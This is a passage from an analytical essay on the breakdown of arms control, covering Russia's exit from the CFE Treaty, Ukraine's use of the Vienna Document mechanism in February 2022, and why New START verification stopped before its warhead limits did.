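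When Russia left the treaty in 2023, it had not carried out the treaty's main obligations for almost 16 years. Its exit did not reduce the information NATO governments received about Russian forces, because they had received none under the CFE since 2007. They had continued to receive some Russian data under the less detailed Vienna Document until December 2021.

NATO members were still keeping to the treaty's limits on their forces without Russian reciprocity. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, said that suspending the treaty would remove restrictions on the alliance's planning, deployments and exercises. Russia's exit therefore had a practical disadvantage for Russia, because it gave NATO members a reason to drop those limits.

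The allies suspended the treaty in different ways. The United States suspended it towards every other party from 7 December 2023. Norway dropped all the treaty's limits when its suspension took effect on 21 February 2024, 90 days after it notified the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records. Germany also suspended the treaty, but intended to keep to its national ceilings and was willing to go on sharing data with interested European countries, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by the Federal Foreign Office on the suspension of the Treaty* (2023).

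Germany stressed that the allies had not withdrawn and could resume the treaty if Russia changed its conduct. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE* called that possibility largely theoretical. Russia had already ruled out a return to the treaty. Its Foreign Ministry said on the day of the exit that arms control agreements with NATO members were impossible for the time being, TASS reported. A week later Iulia Zhdanova, a Russian delegate in Vienna, told the OSCE that even after the present crisis there would be "no going back to the old CFE Treaty" (Zhdanova (2023), in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*).

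### Who was to blame

Zhdanova blamed NATO for expanding eastwards and for refusing, under American pressure, to ratify the adapted treaty. She called Finland's accession to NATO and Sweden's application the "last straw". NATO blamed Russia for invading another member of the treaty and for a series of earlier actions that undermined European security. It said Russia had disregarded principles including host-nation consent, the rule that a state may station troops abroad only with the host's agreement.

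Russia had a reasonable complaint that the original treaty's group ceilings assumed an alliance that no longer existed and that the treaty placed no limits on four new NATO members. Simonet traces the treaty's loss of relevance to NATO's first enlargement talks and says that ratification of the adapted treaty stalled over the Bush administration's demand for Russian troop withdrawals. NATO members could have ratified it and continued to press Russia separately on Georgia and Moldova. That would have tested Russia's claim that it wanted the treaty to work, but NATO members would have lost their main leverage for getting the troops out.

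Russia was wrong to say in 2007 that withdrawing its troops from Georgia and Moldova had nothing to do with the CFE. Article IV of the original treaty did not allow a member to station forces in another member's territory without its agreement, and Georgia and Moldova did not agree. Finland's accession to NATO is also a weak explanation for Russia's exit, because Finland and Sweden applied to join only after Russia invaded Ukraine, long after Russia had stopped observing the treaty's limits.

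Zhdanova also accused the NATO members of hypocrisy, since they had condemned Russia in 2007 for suspending a treaty with no suspension clause and then suspended it themselves. They were inconsistent, but their legal grounds were stronger than Russia's had been. In 2007 Russia objected mainly to other states' refusal to ratify a new agreement, which they had no duty to ratify. When the NATO members suspended the treaty in 2023, Russia, which had the largest armed forces in Europe, had left it and was at war with another party to it. Zhdanova's complaint that the allies had merely announced their decision is partly justified for the United States, which announced its suspension one month ahead, although the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally requires three months' notice. The complaint does not apply to Norway, which gave 90 days' formal notice.

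Some Western critics thought their governments had cared too little about the treaty. A week before the invasion, Responsible Statecraft (2022) called its destruction a clear signal that efforts to build an inclusive European security system had failed. But the treaty's collapse may have resulted from worsening relations more than it caused them. Russia wanted a sphere of influence in Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine that the treaty's rule on consent did not allow, and ratifying the treaty would not have removed that conflict.

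### The end of Open Skies

Before the invasion, European states had also lost an agreed way to watch one another from the air. According to Time, the 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory to look for military build-ups. Each member had to accept a set number of flights, and members could obtain copies of the images. The treaty was most useful to smaller states without their own spy satellites.

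The United States accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty, mainly by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's separatist regions. The first Trump administration also questioned whether the treaty served American security, and withdrew on 22 November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia said the remaining members had not guaranteed that they would keep their images of Russia from Washington, and left in December 2021. By then it was massing troops around Ukraine, and European governments had to follow the build-up without flights over Russia. Satellites still showed much of it, so the flights were missed more as a source of shared, undisputed evidence than as a source of warning.

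Simonet suggests reviving parts of both treaties to support a ceasefire in Ukraine. He cites the arms control agreement that followed the Bosnian war. It borrowed the CFE's five weapons categories and its inspections, and led to the destruction of 6,580 heavy weapons. An agreement for Ukraine would also have to cover drones, which have had a major effect on the war.

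## Ukraine's use of the Vienna Document before the invasion

The Vienna Document gave Ukraine a formal way to demand that Russia explain the troops it was massing on the border. Ukraine had few other ways to do so by early 2022, because Russia had stopped implementing the CFE treaty in 2007 and had left Open Skies in December 2021. Ukraine demanded an explanation on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Russia replied late, disclosed no troop numbers and attended none of the meetings that followed.

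### What the Document requires

Every December, each state sends the others a list of its forces that covers land forces down to brigades and regiments, according to the text of the Vienna Document, the OSCE's *Венский документ 2011 года о мерах укрепления доверия и безопасности* (2011). The list gives each unit's peacetime strength, its main weapons and the location of its headquarters to the nearest 10 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 300 metres from north to south. It shows where a unit is normally based, so a state could send an accurate list while the unit was camped on a neighbour's border.

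A state must also report plans to temporarily add more than 1,000 people to a regular combat unit, or more than 3,000 to a regular division, corps or army, for over 21 days. It must normally give 42 days' notice. This rule does not cover moving a fully manned unit to a border, because the move adds nobody to the unit.

Under the Vienna Document, a state must give 42 days' notice of any exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops under a single operational command, and must invite foreign observers if the number reaches 13,000. It must also report large concentrations of troops. Other states can send inspectors to an area of their choice to check whether an activity that requires notice is under way.

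The risk-reduction mechanism, in Chapter III, has three steps:

1. A state that is worried about another's unusual and unscheduled military activity asks for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply.
2. If the reply does not settle the matter, the first state can request a meeting, which must take place within 48 hours. Other interested states can attend.
3. Either state can then call a meeting of all 57 OSCE members, again within 48 hours, to recommend ways of calming the situation.

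The procedure can take six days. The Document encourages the state being questioned to invite other states to visit the area, but does not require it to. The OSCE takes decisions by consensus, so that state can block any formal decision against it.

### The request of April 2021

Ukraine had used the mechanism ten months earlier. On 30 March 2021, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, its commander-in-chief said Russia had deployed 28 battalion tactical groups (combat units of several hundred troops or more) along the border and in occupied territory. Ukraine invoked the mechanism on 7 April, Rubryka's *Escalation in the east* reports. Russia answered that it was not conducting any such activity and boycotted the meeting that followed on 10 April, according to Suspilne's *Russia refused to explain the increase in its troops*.

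All the OSCE states were then invited to a joint meeting on 14 April, where many called on Moscow to de-escalate (Ukrinform's *Escalation in eastern Ukraine*). Russia apparently spoke at this meeting, because the US Mission to the OSCE (2021) published a reply to its remarks. Russia later announced that its troops were going home, but Ukraine complained that they had left equipment near the border.

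The mechanism had a poor record even before 2021. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) lists several uses in 1991, one in 1999, three in 2008 and several in 2014. In 1999, Belarus used it to ask other states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and says that they ignored some of its requests. If so, other states had left such questions unanswered before Russia did.

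### From 11 to 24 February 2022

On 11 February 2022 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Ukraine had triggered the Vienna Document mechanism, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine askes Russia to provide clarifications on military activities* (2022). Ukraine asked Russia about its military activity near Ukraine's borders and in occupied Crimea, including how many troops, which units and what weapons were involved.

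The deadline passed on Sunday without a reply, and Kuleba asked to meet with Russia and all the other OSCE states within 48 hours. About 130,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's borders at the time, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022).

Russia replied formally on Monday 14 February that it was not conducting any significant military activity that required notice under the Document, that Chapter III therefore did not apply, and that it would not attend any meetings (Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*). Ukraine rejected the letter as late and lacking substance, Suspilne reported. The same day, the OSCE's secretary general sent every member state an early warning about the risk of escalation.

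On Tuesday, 44 states met in Vienna without Russia, although the OSCE's chairman, the Polish foreign minister Zbigniew Rau, was visiting Moscow that day. The American delegation asked whether Russia intended to land troops from the Black Sea and, if so, where and how many. On Wednesday, according to Britain, Russian delegates told the OSCE's military forum that they would never take part in the mechanism.

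Russia still attended some OSCE meetings. On 17 February the Russian delegation ridiculed Western predictions of an invasion at a meeting of the Permanent Council, the OSCE's main decision-making body. The OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022) records Russia's list of predicted dates that had passed without an attack, from April 2021 to 16 February. On 17 February Ukraine counted more than 40 attacks along the front line in the Donbas. One shell hit a building where 20 children were in day care, and three adults suffered concussion.

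The joint meeting on Ukraine's request took place on Friday 18 February. Russia stayed away and had already objected to any decisions there, TASS reported. The statements in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) include two estimates of the Russian force:

- Ukraine counted 126,500 to 150,000 troops near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks and about 430 combat aircraft.
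- The United States counted 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Its figure also included Russia's National Guard, other internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine.

The meeting lasted just over two hours. States called on Russia to answer the questions, admit visitors and withdraw its troops. They attached their recommendations to the minutes. Ukraine had warned against ending the meeting with proposals that Russia would probably ignore.

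On Monday 21 February Putin recognised the two separatist regions in the Donbas as independent and ordered troops into them. The invasion began three days later. The Permanent Council met again that day, and the delegation of Belarus, from whose territory Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv, complained that nobody had listened to its warnings about escalation (Belarusian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Delegation of Belarus on the OSCE Permanent Council meeting*, 2022).

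### What Belarus told the Baltic states

Lithuania had sent Belarus a similar request on 9 February, also on behalf of Latvia and Estonia, about the Russian-Belarusian exercise "Union Resolve 2022", according to Pozirk's *Baltic States request OSCE meeting with the delegation of Belarus* (2022). Estonia does not border Belarus, and Latvia said openly that the request was really about the foreign troops on Ukraine's border.

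| | Ukraine's request to Russia | Baltic states' request to Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 11 February | 9 February |
| Written reply | 14 February, after the deadline | 11 February according to the EU, 12 February according to Belarus |
| First meeting | 15 February, Russia absent | 14 February, Belarus present |
| Joint meeting of all states | 18 February, Russia absent | 16 February, Belarus present, Russia absent |
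| Offer of observers | None | Lithuania and Latvia invited for 18 to 20 February |
| Number of troops | Not given | Not given |

Belarus insisted that the exercise was too small to require notice and that everything it had disclosed was voluntary. It had described the exercise in two statements at the OSCE, briefed foreign military attachés and accredited more than 150 journalists from 17 countries. It accused the Baltic states of politicising the matter and of responding in the media to its answers before replying to Belarus.

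Lithuania wanted to know how many troops were taking part, what weapons they had and when the Russian troops would leave. Belarus did not give this information, even at the joint meeting. Latvia's ambassador found it hard to believe that tens of thousands of soldiers could be in a country without its government knowing the number. The Baltic states welcomed the invitation to observe, but the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) records Lithuania's objection that voluntary gestures could not replace agreed measures.

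In one useful part of its reply, Belarus acknowledged that some Russian units from the Eastern Military District, which covers Russia's Far East, were performing tasks outside the exercise. Belarus described these tasks as border defence. Ukraine said that 15 Russian battalion tactical groups were in Belarus, mostly around Brest, Mozyr and Gomel, near the Ukrainian border.

Belarus cooperated more than Russia did, but its reassurances were more misleading than Russia's silence. Ukraine called its bilateral contacts with the Belarusian military a positive sign, and eight days later Russian troops crossed the border from Belarus. Belarusian diplomats may not have known of the Russian plan, but Belarus's participation in meetings did not guarantee that it would share the important facts.

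### How Russia and Belarus avoided the rules

Russia and Belarus both said that their activities fell below the Document's thresholds. A state can formally stay below them by dividing a large operation into smaller ones, each with its own commander and fewer than 9,000 troops. The United States estimated that roughly 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus, which would have required at least four separate exercises. Ukraine's lowest estimate of the whole Russian force would have required 15. Belarus made such a division harder to believe by describing its exercise as a single "complex event", and one of its generals had said in January that almost all of its armed forces would take part.

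If a state calls an exercise without warning its own troops, the 42-day rule does not apply, and the state has to inform others only when the exercise begins. It need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception exists so that armies can test their readiness, but it also lets a state assemble a large force before others have a right to ask about it under the ordinary rules. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could be more open about such readiness checks.

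Inspections could have tested these claims, but Russia and Belarus refused them on health grounds. Latvia asked to inspect in Belarus while tens of thousands of troops were training there, and Belarus refused, citing COVID-19. An inspection team has at most four members, far fewer than the number of journalists Belarus had accredited. Canada said Russia had routinely inspected other countries under the Vienna Document while obstructing visits to its own territory.

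None of these gaps excused Russia from answering Ukraine. The thresholds determine when a state must announce an exercise, whereas the risk-reduction mechanism covers unusual activity that worries another state. A statement entered in the OSCE's records after the 2021 build-up noted that the mechanism has no numerical threshold. Sweden argued in 2022 that the state being questioned cannot decide whether others have reason to worry. Russia's best reply would have been that the mechanism covers only "militarily significant" activity, a term the Document does not define, but it could hardly have called a force of over 126,000, fourteen times the threshold for announcing an exercise, insignificant.

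### Whether the refusal was a warning

A refusal is a useful warning only if a state planning an attack is much more likely to refuse than one that is not. For example, a government might have thought on 10 February that an invasion was 50 per cent likely. If Russia was certain to refuse when planning to invade, and 80 per cent likely to refuse when it only wanted to put pressure on Ukraine, the refusal should have raised that government's estimate to about 56 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is illustrative, but Russia had also refused to explain itself in April 2021 and did not invade for another ten months.

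Russia had apparently spoken at the joint meeting in 2021, but in 2022 it avoided both meetings and permanently rejected the mechanism, which made the warning slightly stronger. Britain concluded from three months of Russian refusals that Moscow's intentions were "malign".

Governments had much stronger evidence from sources other than the Vienna Document. Satellites showed Russian troops arriving, and Canada cited publicly available images to challenge Russia's claim that some were leaving. At the meeting on 18 February, the United States said it had learned weeks earlier that Russia was planning to stage a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext, and that Putin could invade at any moment. President Joe Biden said the same day that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. The United States, Britain and Canada had already evacuated or moved embassy staff from Kyiv and told their citizens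 to leave Ukraine.

Governments drew different conclusions from this evidence. On 18 February France and Germany condemned Russia's boycott, but they also promised to hold Russia to its announcement that some troops would return to base, and they kept their monitors in Ukraine. Ukrainian leaders had doubted the American predictions, and the Russian delegation quoted them on 17 February. All these governments could see Russia's refusal for themselves, whereas they had to trust Washington on the American intelligence. But the refusal was too ambiguous to settle their disagreement about what Russia would do.

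The mechanism's main achievement was to put Russia's position on record. Russia could easily have explained an exercise, but instead stated in writing that it was doing nothing significant. Ukraine could show that it had tried the agreed procedure first. States without their own satellites also heard the American and Ukrainian estimates in a forum where Russia could have disputed them. These benefits were diplomatic, and there is no sign that they affected Russia's military plans.

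Belarus argued that the Vienna Document's mechanism had never produced results and that its accusatory debates made tensions worse. The mechanism has produced almost no results in the crises since 1999, but it is doubtful that the debates made tensions worse. Russia had been assembling its force for months before Ukraine sent its request, so the meetings in Vienna are very unlikely to have caused the escalation.

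### The Document since the invasion

Most states still implement the Vienna Document. Russia's last annual data described its forces as of 1 January 2022, less than eight weeks before the invasion. It has submitted no annual data since, although it was still sending quarterly summary messages in January 2024.

By October 2014, in the first months of the earlier conflict, 11 states including Ukraine had made five verification visits in Russia, according to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*. States also made 19 visits in Ukraine, though not to the areas outside government control. Russia therefore allowed some inspections while fighting a war it denied fighting, but it has not done so in the war it began openly in 2022.

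Closing the gaps in the Vienna Document would require a new text and the agreement of all 57 states. Western governments sought stricter rules in 2016 and 2018, while Russia wanted to keep the 2011 version with the additions that states had already agreed. In February 2022 the United States and Lithuania again called for talks on modernising the Document. Lower thresholds and earlier notice of snap exercises would make it harder for a government to use technicalities to hide a build-up, but would not help if it refused to answer questions.

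Russia still takes part in the forum that oversees the Document. In January 2025 it made a joint declaration there with Belarus on strengthening the forum's foundations, in which they recognised that the security of every OSCE state is "inseparably linked to that of all the others" (Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement* (2025)).

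## Why verification stopped before the limits did

Russia stopped some arms control measures within months of invading Ukraine and kept others going for years. The table compares seven measures on four features that might explain the difference.

| Measure | Needs foreigners on home soil | Needs a new act by each side every time | Exposes military secrets | Shared among many states | When it stopped |
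|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections (New START) | Yes | Yes | Yes, more than any other measure | No | Paused March 2020, refused August 2022 |
| Data exchange (New START) | No | Yes, every six months | Yes | No | Early 2023 |
| Notifications (New START) | No | Yes, several a day | Yes | No | Russia February 2023, United States June 2023 |
| Launch notices (1988 agreement) | No | Yes, before each launch | Very little | No | Still sent in August 2026 |
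| Satellites | No | No | Yes, whatever is visible from above | No | Still in use |
| IMS stations | Rarely, for repairs | No, they transmit automatically | Rarely | Yes | Still sending data |
| Warhead limits | No | No | No | No | Expired February 2026 |

The three measures that stopped before the limits all required each side to take a new action every time, and that action gave the other side information about its forces. Launch notices also require a new action each time, but they disclose only a test that the other side's sensors would probably detect anyway. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on states to announce such launches a day ahead. RT reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry replied that the appeal did not concern Russia, which already exchanged these notices with the United States. Satellites reveal a great deal, but a state cannot prevent this just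 by withholding information. It would have to hide its forces or attack the satellites.

These features explain which measures were easy to stop, but not why Russia wanted to stop them. Russia probably timed the suspension to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and the risk of exposing its forces helps explain which measures it dropped. The pandemic made the first step easier because inspections had already been halted for two years when the war began.

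### Access that also helps an enemy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use the information to win a war or an arms race. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, states either reach no agreement or limit only what they can monitor from outside.

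In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other punishes it if it finds out. Let λ be the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let G be the arming state's gain from success, compared with being caught, and S the value that the two sides together save by keeping the agreement. Leaving out the cost of arming, an agreement can hold if:

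[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose a secret build-up has a 20 per cent chance of success. If G is three times S, the other side needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If G is only one and a half times S, 12.5 per cent is enough.

The warhead limits could therefore survive with little monitoring. Twenty or thirty extra warheads would have gained Russia almost nothing, and American satellites would probably have detected an excess large enough to matter. After February 2023, New START's limits in effect became what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed deal", an agreement that each side monitors only from outside.

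The model describes how states reach agreements, so it has to be extended to cover the collapse of an existing one. War reduces how much access a state can safely allow, because an enemy can act on what inspectors learn. A state worried about exposure should then stop the most revealing measures first, keep those that reveal little, and guard the most endangered bases most closely.

Russia's conduct fits the first two predictions. Inspections ended first, then data and notifications, while launch notices and the monitoring stations continued. Russia's conduct does not fit the third prediction, because it closed every base to inspectors at once, regardless of distance from Ukraine, and did so before the first drone strike on Engels. The inspectors also learned fairly little that would help an attacker. They counted covered shapes on one missile under escort, at bases that satellites had located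 long before.

Exposure could still have mattered more to Russia than to the United States. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the more open United States tended to favour cooperative monitoring and the more closed Soviet Union tended to resist it. Russian planners can read American budget documents and congressional reports about US nuclear forces, while American planners have far fewer comparable sources on Russia's. Inspections therefore revealed more about Russia than about the United States, and Russia lost less information when they ended.

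Iraq is a clearer case of a state refusing access to protect itself. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the American-led invasion of 2003, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. The office had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. His fears were reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

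The comparison with Iraq is a reason not to treat Russia's refusal as proof that it was hiding extra warheads, and the U.S. State Department did not treat it that way. It also suggests that Russia was concerned about more than exposure. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at certain sensitive sites, whereas Russia exempted all of its facilities and later stopped sending data it had shared for twelve years.

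Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The test ban network shares more than that, because the CTBTO sends the stations' raw recordings to every signatory. Russia accepts this, partly because it cannot withhold them from only the United States.

Data sharing did not continue under every agreement, however. Russia stopped sending its CFE data, which had gone to about 30 states, and its Vienna Document data, which had gone to more than 50. Both required Russia to compile and send a list of its own units, whereas the monitoring stations transmit unless someone turns them off.

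### Inspections as a means of pressure

A state can stop inspections with a single diplomatic note. The other side notices immediately, and the state can readmit inspectors within weeks if it gets what it wants. Exceeding the warhead limits would have been a much clumsier way for Russia to put pressure on Washington. A secret breach would have created no pressure, and the United States could have responded to an open one by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles, which have room for many more extra warheads than Russia's do.

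International law also encourages states to retaliate by suspending verification rather than exceeding the limits. A countermeasure has to be reversible, and it is easier to resume sending data than to unload warheads from submarines. The American countermeasures of 2023 suspended verification measures.

Russian officials openly linked the suspension to the war. In March 2023, Ryabkov told a UN disarmament conference that it was a response to American and NATO action on Ukraine, Fortune (2023) reported. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Lavrov said in January 2024 that arms control talks were impossible while Washington gave Ukraine military support.

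A government using verification as leverage should withhold something the other side values, say what it wants in return and restore the measure once its terms are met. Russia withheld something Washington wanted but was vague about what it wanted in return. *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) reports that Pranay Vaddi, the White House official responsible for arms control, was disappointed that Russia had not even made a counterproposal.

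The change of American president in 2025 was a better test of whether Russia was holding inspections back as a bargaining chip. That October, Ryabkov said he hoped Washington's rejection of the previous administration's "extremely hostile anti-Russian course" was steady (Interfax, 2025). If inspections were a bargaining chip, this was a good time to offer them, at least as part of a larger deal, but Putin's proposal in September had covered only the limits. Russia may have been waiting for a full settlement of the war, or it may no longer have wanted inspectors back on any terms it was likely to be offered.

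Leverage also depends on how badly the other side needs what it has lost. In January 2024 the State Department reported that Russia had probably not exceeded the warhead limit in 2023, and that there was no strategic imbalance that endangered the United States. Washington wanted inspections back, but it could manage without them, and it was not going to abandon Ukraine to get them. Russia lost little by stopping inspections, partly because the limits were not in immediate danger, but for the same reason it gained little leverage.

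### Russia's rejection of compartmentalisation

For decades Washington and Moscow tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes, a practice known as compartmentalisation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they did so because they regarded nuclear weapons as uniquely destructive. They never fully separated the two. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, for example, the US Senate did not ratify SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces.

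In June 2023 Sullivan offered Russia talks without preconditions on nuclear risks and a successor to New START. Flatoff and Kimball recount that Peskov called his remarks "important and positive" three days later. By August, Russian officials said that nuclear talks could not be separated from the wider military situation. In October, according to The Moscow Times (2023), Ryabkov said the Americans wanted a dialogue "in isolation from everything that is going on" and that Russia was not ready for one. On 2 December Russia rejected the offer in writing as "completely inappropriate and absolutely untimely". Vaddi said that Russia had linked arms control to other political issues in a way nobody had done since the Cold War.

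PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), first published in Kommersant, set out the Russian case. It argued that arms control is only a means of preventing war, and that the main threat to Russia came from NATO and the conflict on its border, not from the number of American warheads. If Russia agreed to discuss nuclear weapons separately, the United States would get the talks it wanted and could ignore Russia's other concerns. The article therefore described Russia's offer as a package, "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes from the menu".

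PIR Center also rejected Sullivan's comparison with the Cold War. It argued that the superpowers had no agreements to restrain them during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but in 2023 they still had New START's ceilings to guide their planning, and the centres that exchanged launch notices were working without interruption. It added that time was on Russia's side, because the United States could not increase its arsenal sharply in the next few years.

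This is a plausible account of why Russia felt able to refuse. But it weakens the case against compartmentalisation, because the ceilings and launch notices that made refusal safe were operating separately from the war. A government that refused all separate nuclear cooperation would have stopped them too. Russia applied its rule to inspections, meetings and new negotiations, but exempted the arrangements that protected it with little sacrifice.

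Russia's position therefore does more to explain why the system was not repaired than why its parts broke down in the order they did. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that arms control debates usually focus on how states could prove compliance without exposing themselves to espionage, although both sides must first be open to a deal. Without talks, engineers and lawyers had no chance to design inspections that Russia might have considered safer.

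Russia has held to this linkage since New START expired. According to Reuters (2026), Ryabkov said two days before expiry that the lack of an American reply to Putin's offer was "also an answer" and that dialogue would require far-reaching improvements in American policy towards Russia. In June he acknowledged some American signals of interest but repeated that condition, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

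Other governments also link arms control to wider disputes. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American officials increasingly object to limits that bind only the United States and Russia while China's arsenal grows.

### Travel and the pandemic

Closed airspace and visa problems were probably not the main reason verification stopped, because in February 2023 Russia also stopped providing data and notifications, which required no travel. Until then, only the measures that required travel had stopped.

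The pandemic probably mattered more, because it had already halted New START inspections, and in 2022 Russia only had to decline to restart them. Inspections had continued until March 2020 despite Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, the fighting in eastern Ukraine and Western sanctions. To end them in 2014, Russia would have had to turn inspectors away while inspections were still routine.

The two years also differed in other ways, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the pandemic. The war of 2022 was far larger, the United States was arming Ukraine on a much greater scale, and most of Europe had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft. Russia suspended its implementation of the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and never resumed it, which offers some support for the idea that temporary halts are dangerous.

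However, the pandemic can have cut New START inspections short by only a limited time. COVID-19 never interrupted the data exchange, but Russia ended that too in February 2023, just over six months after refusing inspections. Any inspections still running then would probably have ended as well.

### Agreements that ended in a different order

New START's sequence was not typical. The table sets it beside four other agreements.

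| Agreement | Cooperative verification | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | None | Held for over a decade, then collapsed in the mid-1930s |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | None | Held for its five-year term |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections ended in 2001, as planned | Broken by Russia some years later, according to the United States |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Russia stopped in December 2007 | Russia renounced them on the same day |
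| New START, 2010 | Russia stopped in 2022 and 2023 | Roughly held until expiry in 2026 |

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Some American experts feared having Soviet inspectors in the country's most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed each side to watch one of the other's missile factories continuously. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

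The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, and they ended in May 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied that the missile had a prohibited range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

INF inspections also ended before the treaty's limits did, but for a different reason than under New START. They ended because the two sides had finished destroying the missiles, and neither was trying to apply pressure. Russia then had a strong reason to break the ban, because countries near its borders, including China, were free to build such missiles. The absence of inspectors does not seem enough to bring down a limit, since there is no sign that Russia also went well beyond New START's caps after 2022.

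Continued inspections might not have stopped the 9M729. Inspectors had monitored a factory at Votkinsk, but a different company made the new missile. The United States discovered it without inspectors, and Russia continued with it. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, detection was likely, but Russia valued the gain from the missile more than the agreement.

SALT I shows that two nuclear powers can reach an agreement while one is arming the other's enemy. On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, which received much of its weaponry from the Soviet Union by sea. The Soviet Union still hosted Nixon for a planned summit in Moscow, where he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT I on 26 May. Its interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years.

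Satellites could count most of the launchers that SALT I froze, so neither government had to admit the other's inspectors. The agreement therefore contained none of the measures that Russia stopped in 2022 and 2023. It did contain a promise, later repeated in New START, not to interfere with satellites. Coe and Vaynman argue that an American proposal for a similar freeze failed in 1964 because satellites were not yet good enough.

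Both governments also had their own reasons to want the deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day. Governments have sought disarmament, stability and military advantage through arms control, often in the same agreement. The comparison with Vietnam weakens Russia's claim that a proxy conflict rules out nuclear talks, but it is inexact, because North Vietnam could not attack bomber bases in the United States, whereas Ukraine has attacked bomber bases in Russia.

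SALT II offers a closer parallel to the informal limits of 2023 to 2026. The Senate never ratified it, but both governments said they would respect its limits and broadly did so until the United States deliberately exceeded one of them in November 1986. The limits broadly held through several years of the Soviet war in Afghanistan, even though the United States was arming the Soviets' opponents. Here too, neither country relied on inspectors.

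The test ban negotiations of 1963 also ended with a treaty that governments could verify from a distance. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty left out underground tests, the ones that seemed to require inspections. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not scientific calculations.

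Washington made a similar judgement after 2023. Many American supporters of New START had called inspections essential in 2010, but once Russia had ended them, the Biden administration settled for being able to rule out a large violation. The limits could not have lasted longer than verification without that change, since the administration could have withdrawn from the treaty instead.

The CFE Treaty is an exception to this pattern. In 2007 Russia renounced the limits and the verification together, when it was not openly at war with another member. Its main complaint was about the limits, particularly those on its flanks, so refusing inspectors while keeping the limits would not have addressed it.

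### Whether the limits held only because they cost nothing

Sceptics of arms control would find the order of events easy to explain. They would say that Russia and the United States kept to 1,550 warheads because neither wanted more, and would have done the same without a treaty. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes, without adopting, the school of thought behind this argument, which holds that arms control agreements either reflect what powerful states already want or serve secondary diplomatic goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) takes a similar view, ridiculing the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals.

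Much of the evidence supports the sceptics. The limits failed under the INF and CFE treaties, where Russia wanted something they prohibited. Under New START, both countries had planned their force modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia was also fighting an expensive war.

Practical disadvantages also discouraged the United States from loading more weapons onto its bombers. New START's counting rule left it free to add hundreds, but the United States has kept its bombers off alert and their weapons in storage since 1992 because loaded bombers would be more vulnerable to accidents and terrorist attacks.

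But each side's interest in restraint may have depended on what it expected the other to do. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, exceeding the limits alone at 2, both sides exceeding them at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If a government believes the other will hold back with probability p, it can expect 3p from keeping to the limits and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from exceeding them. Keeping to the limits is therefore the better choice when p is above 50 per cent.

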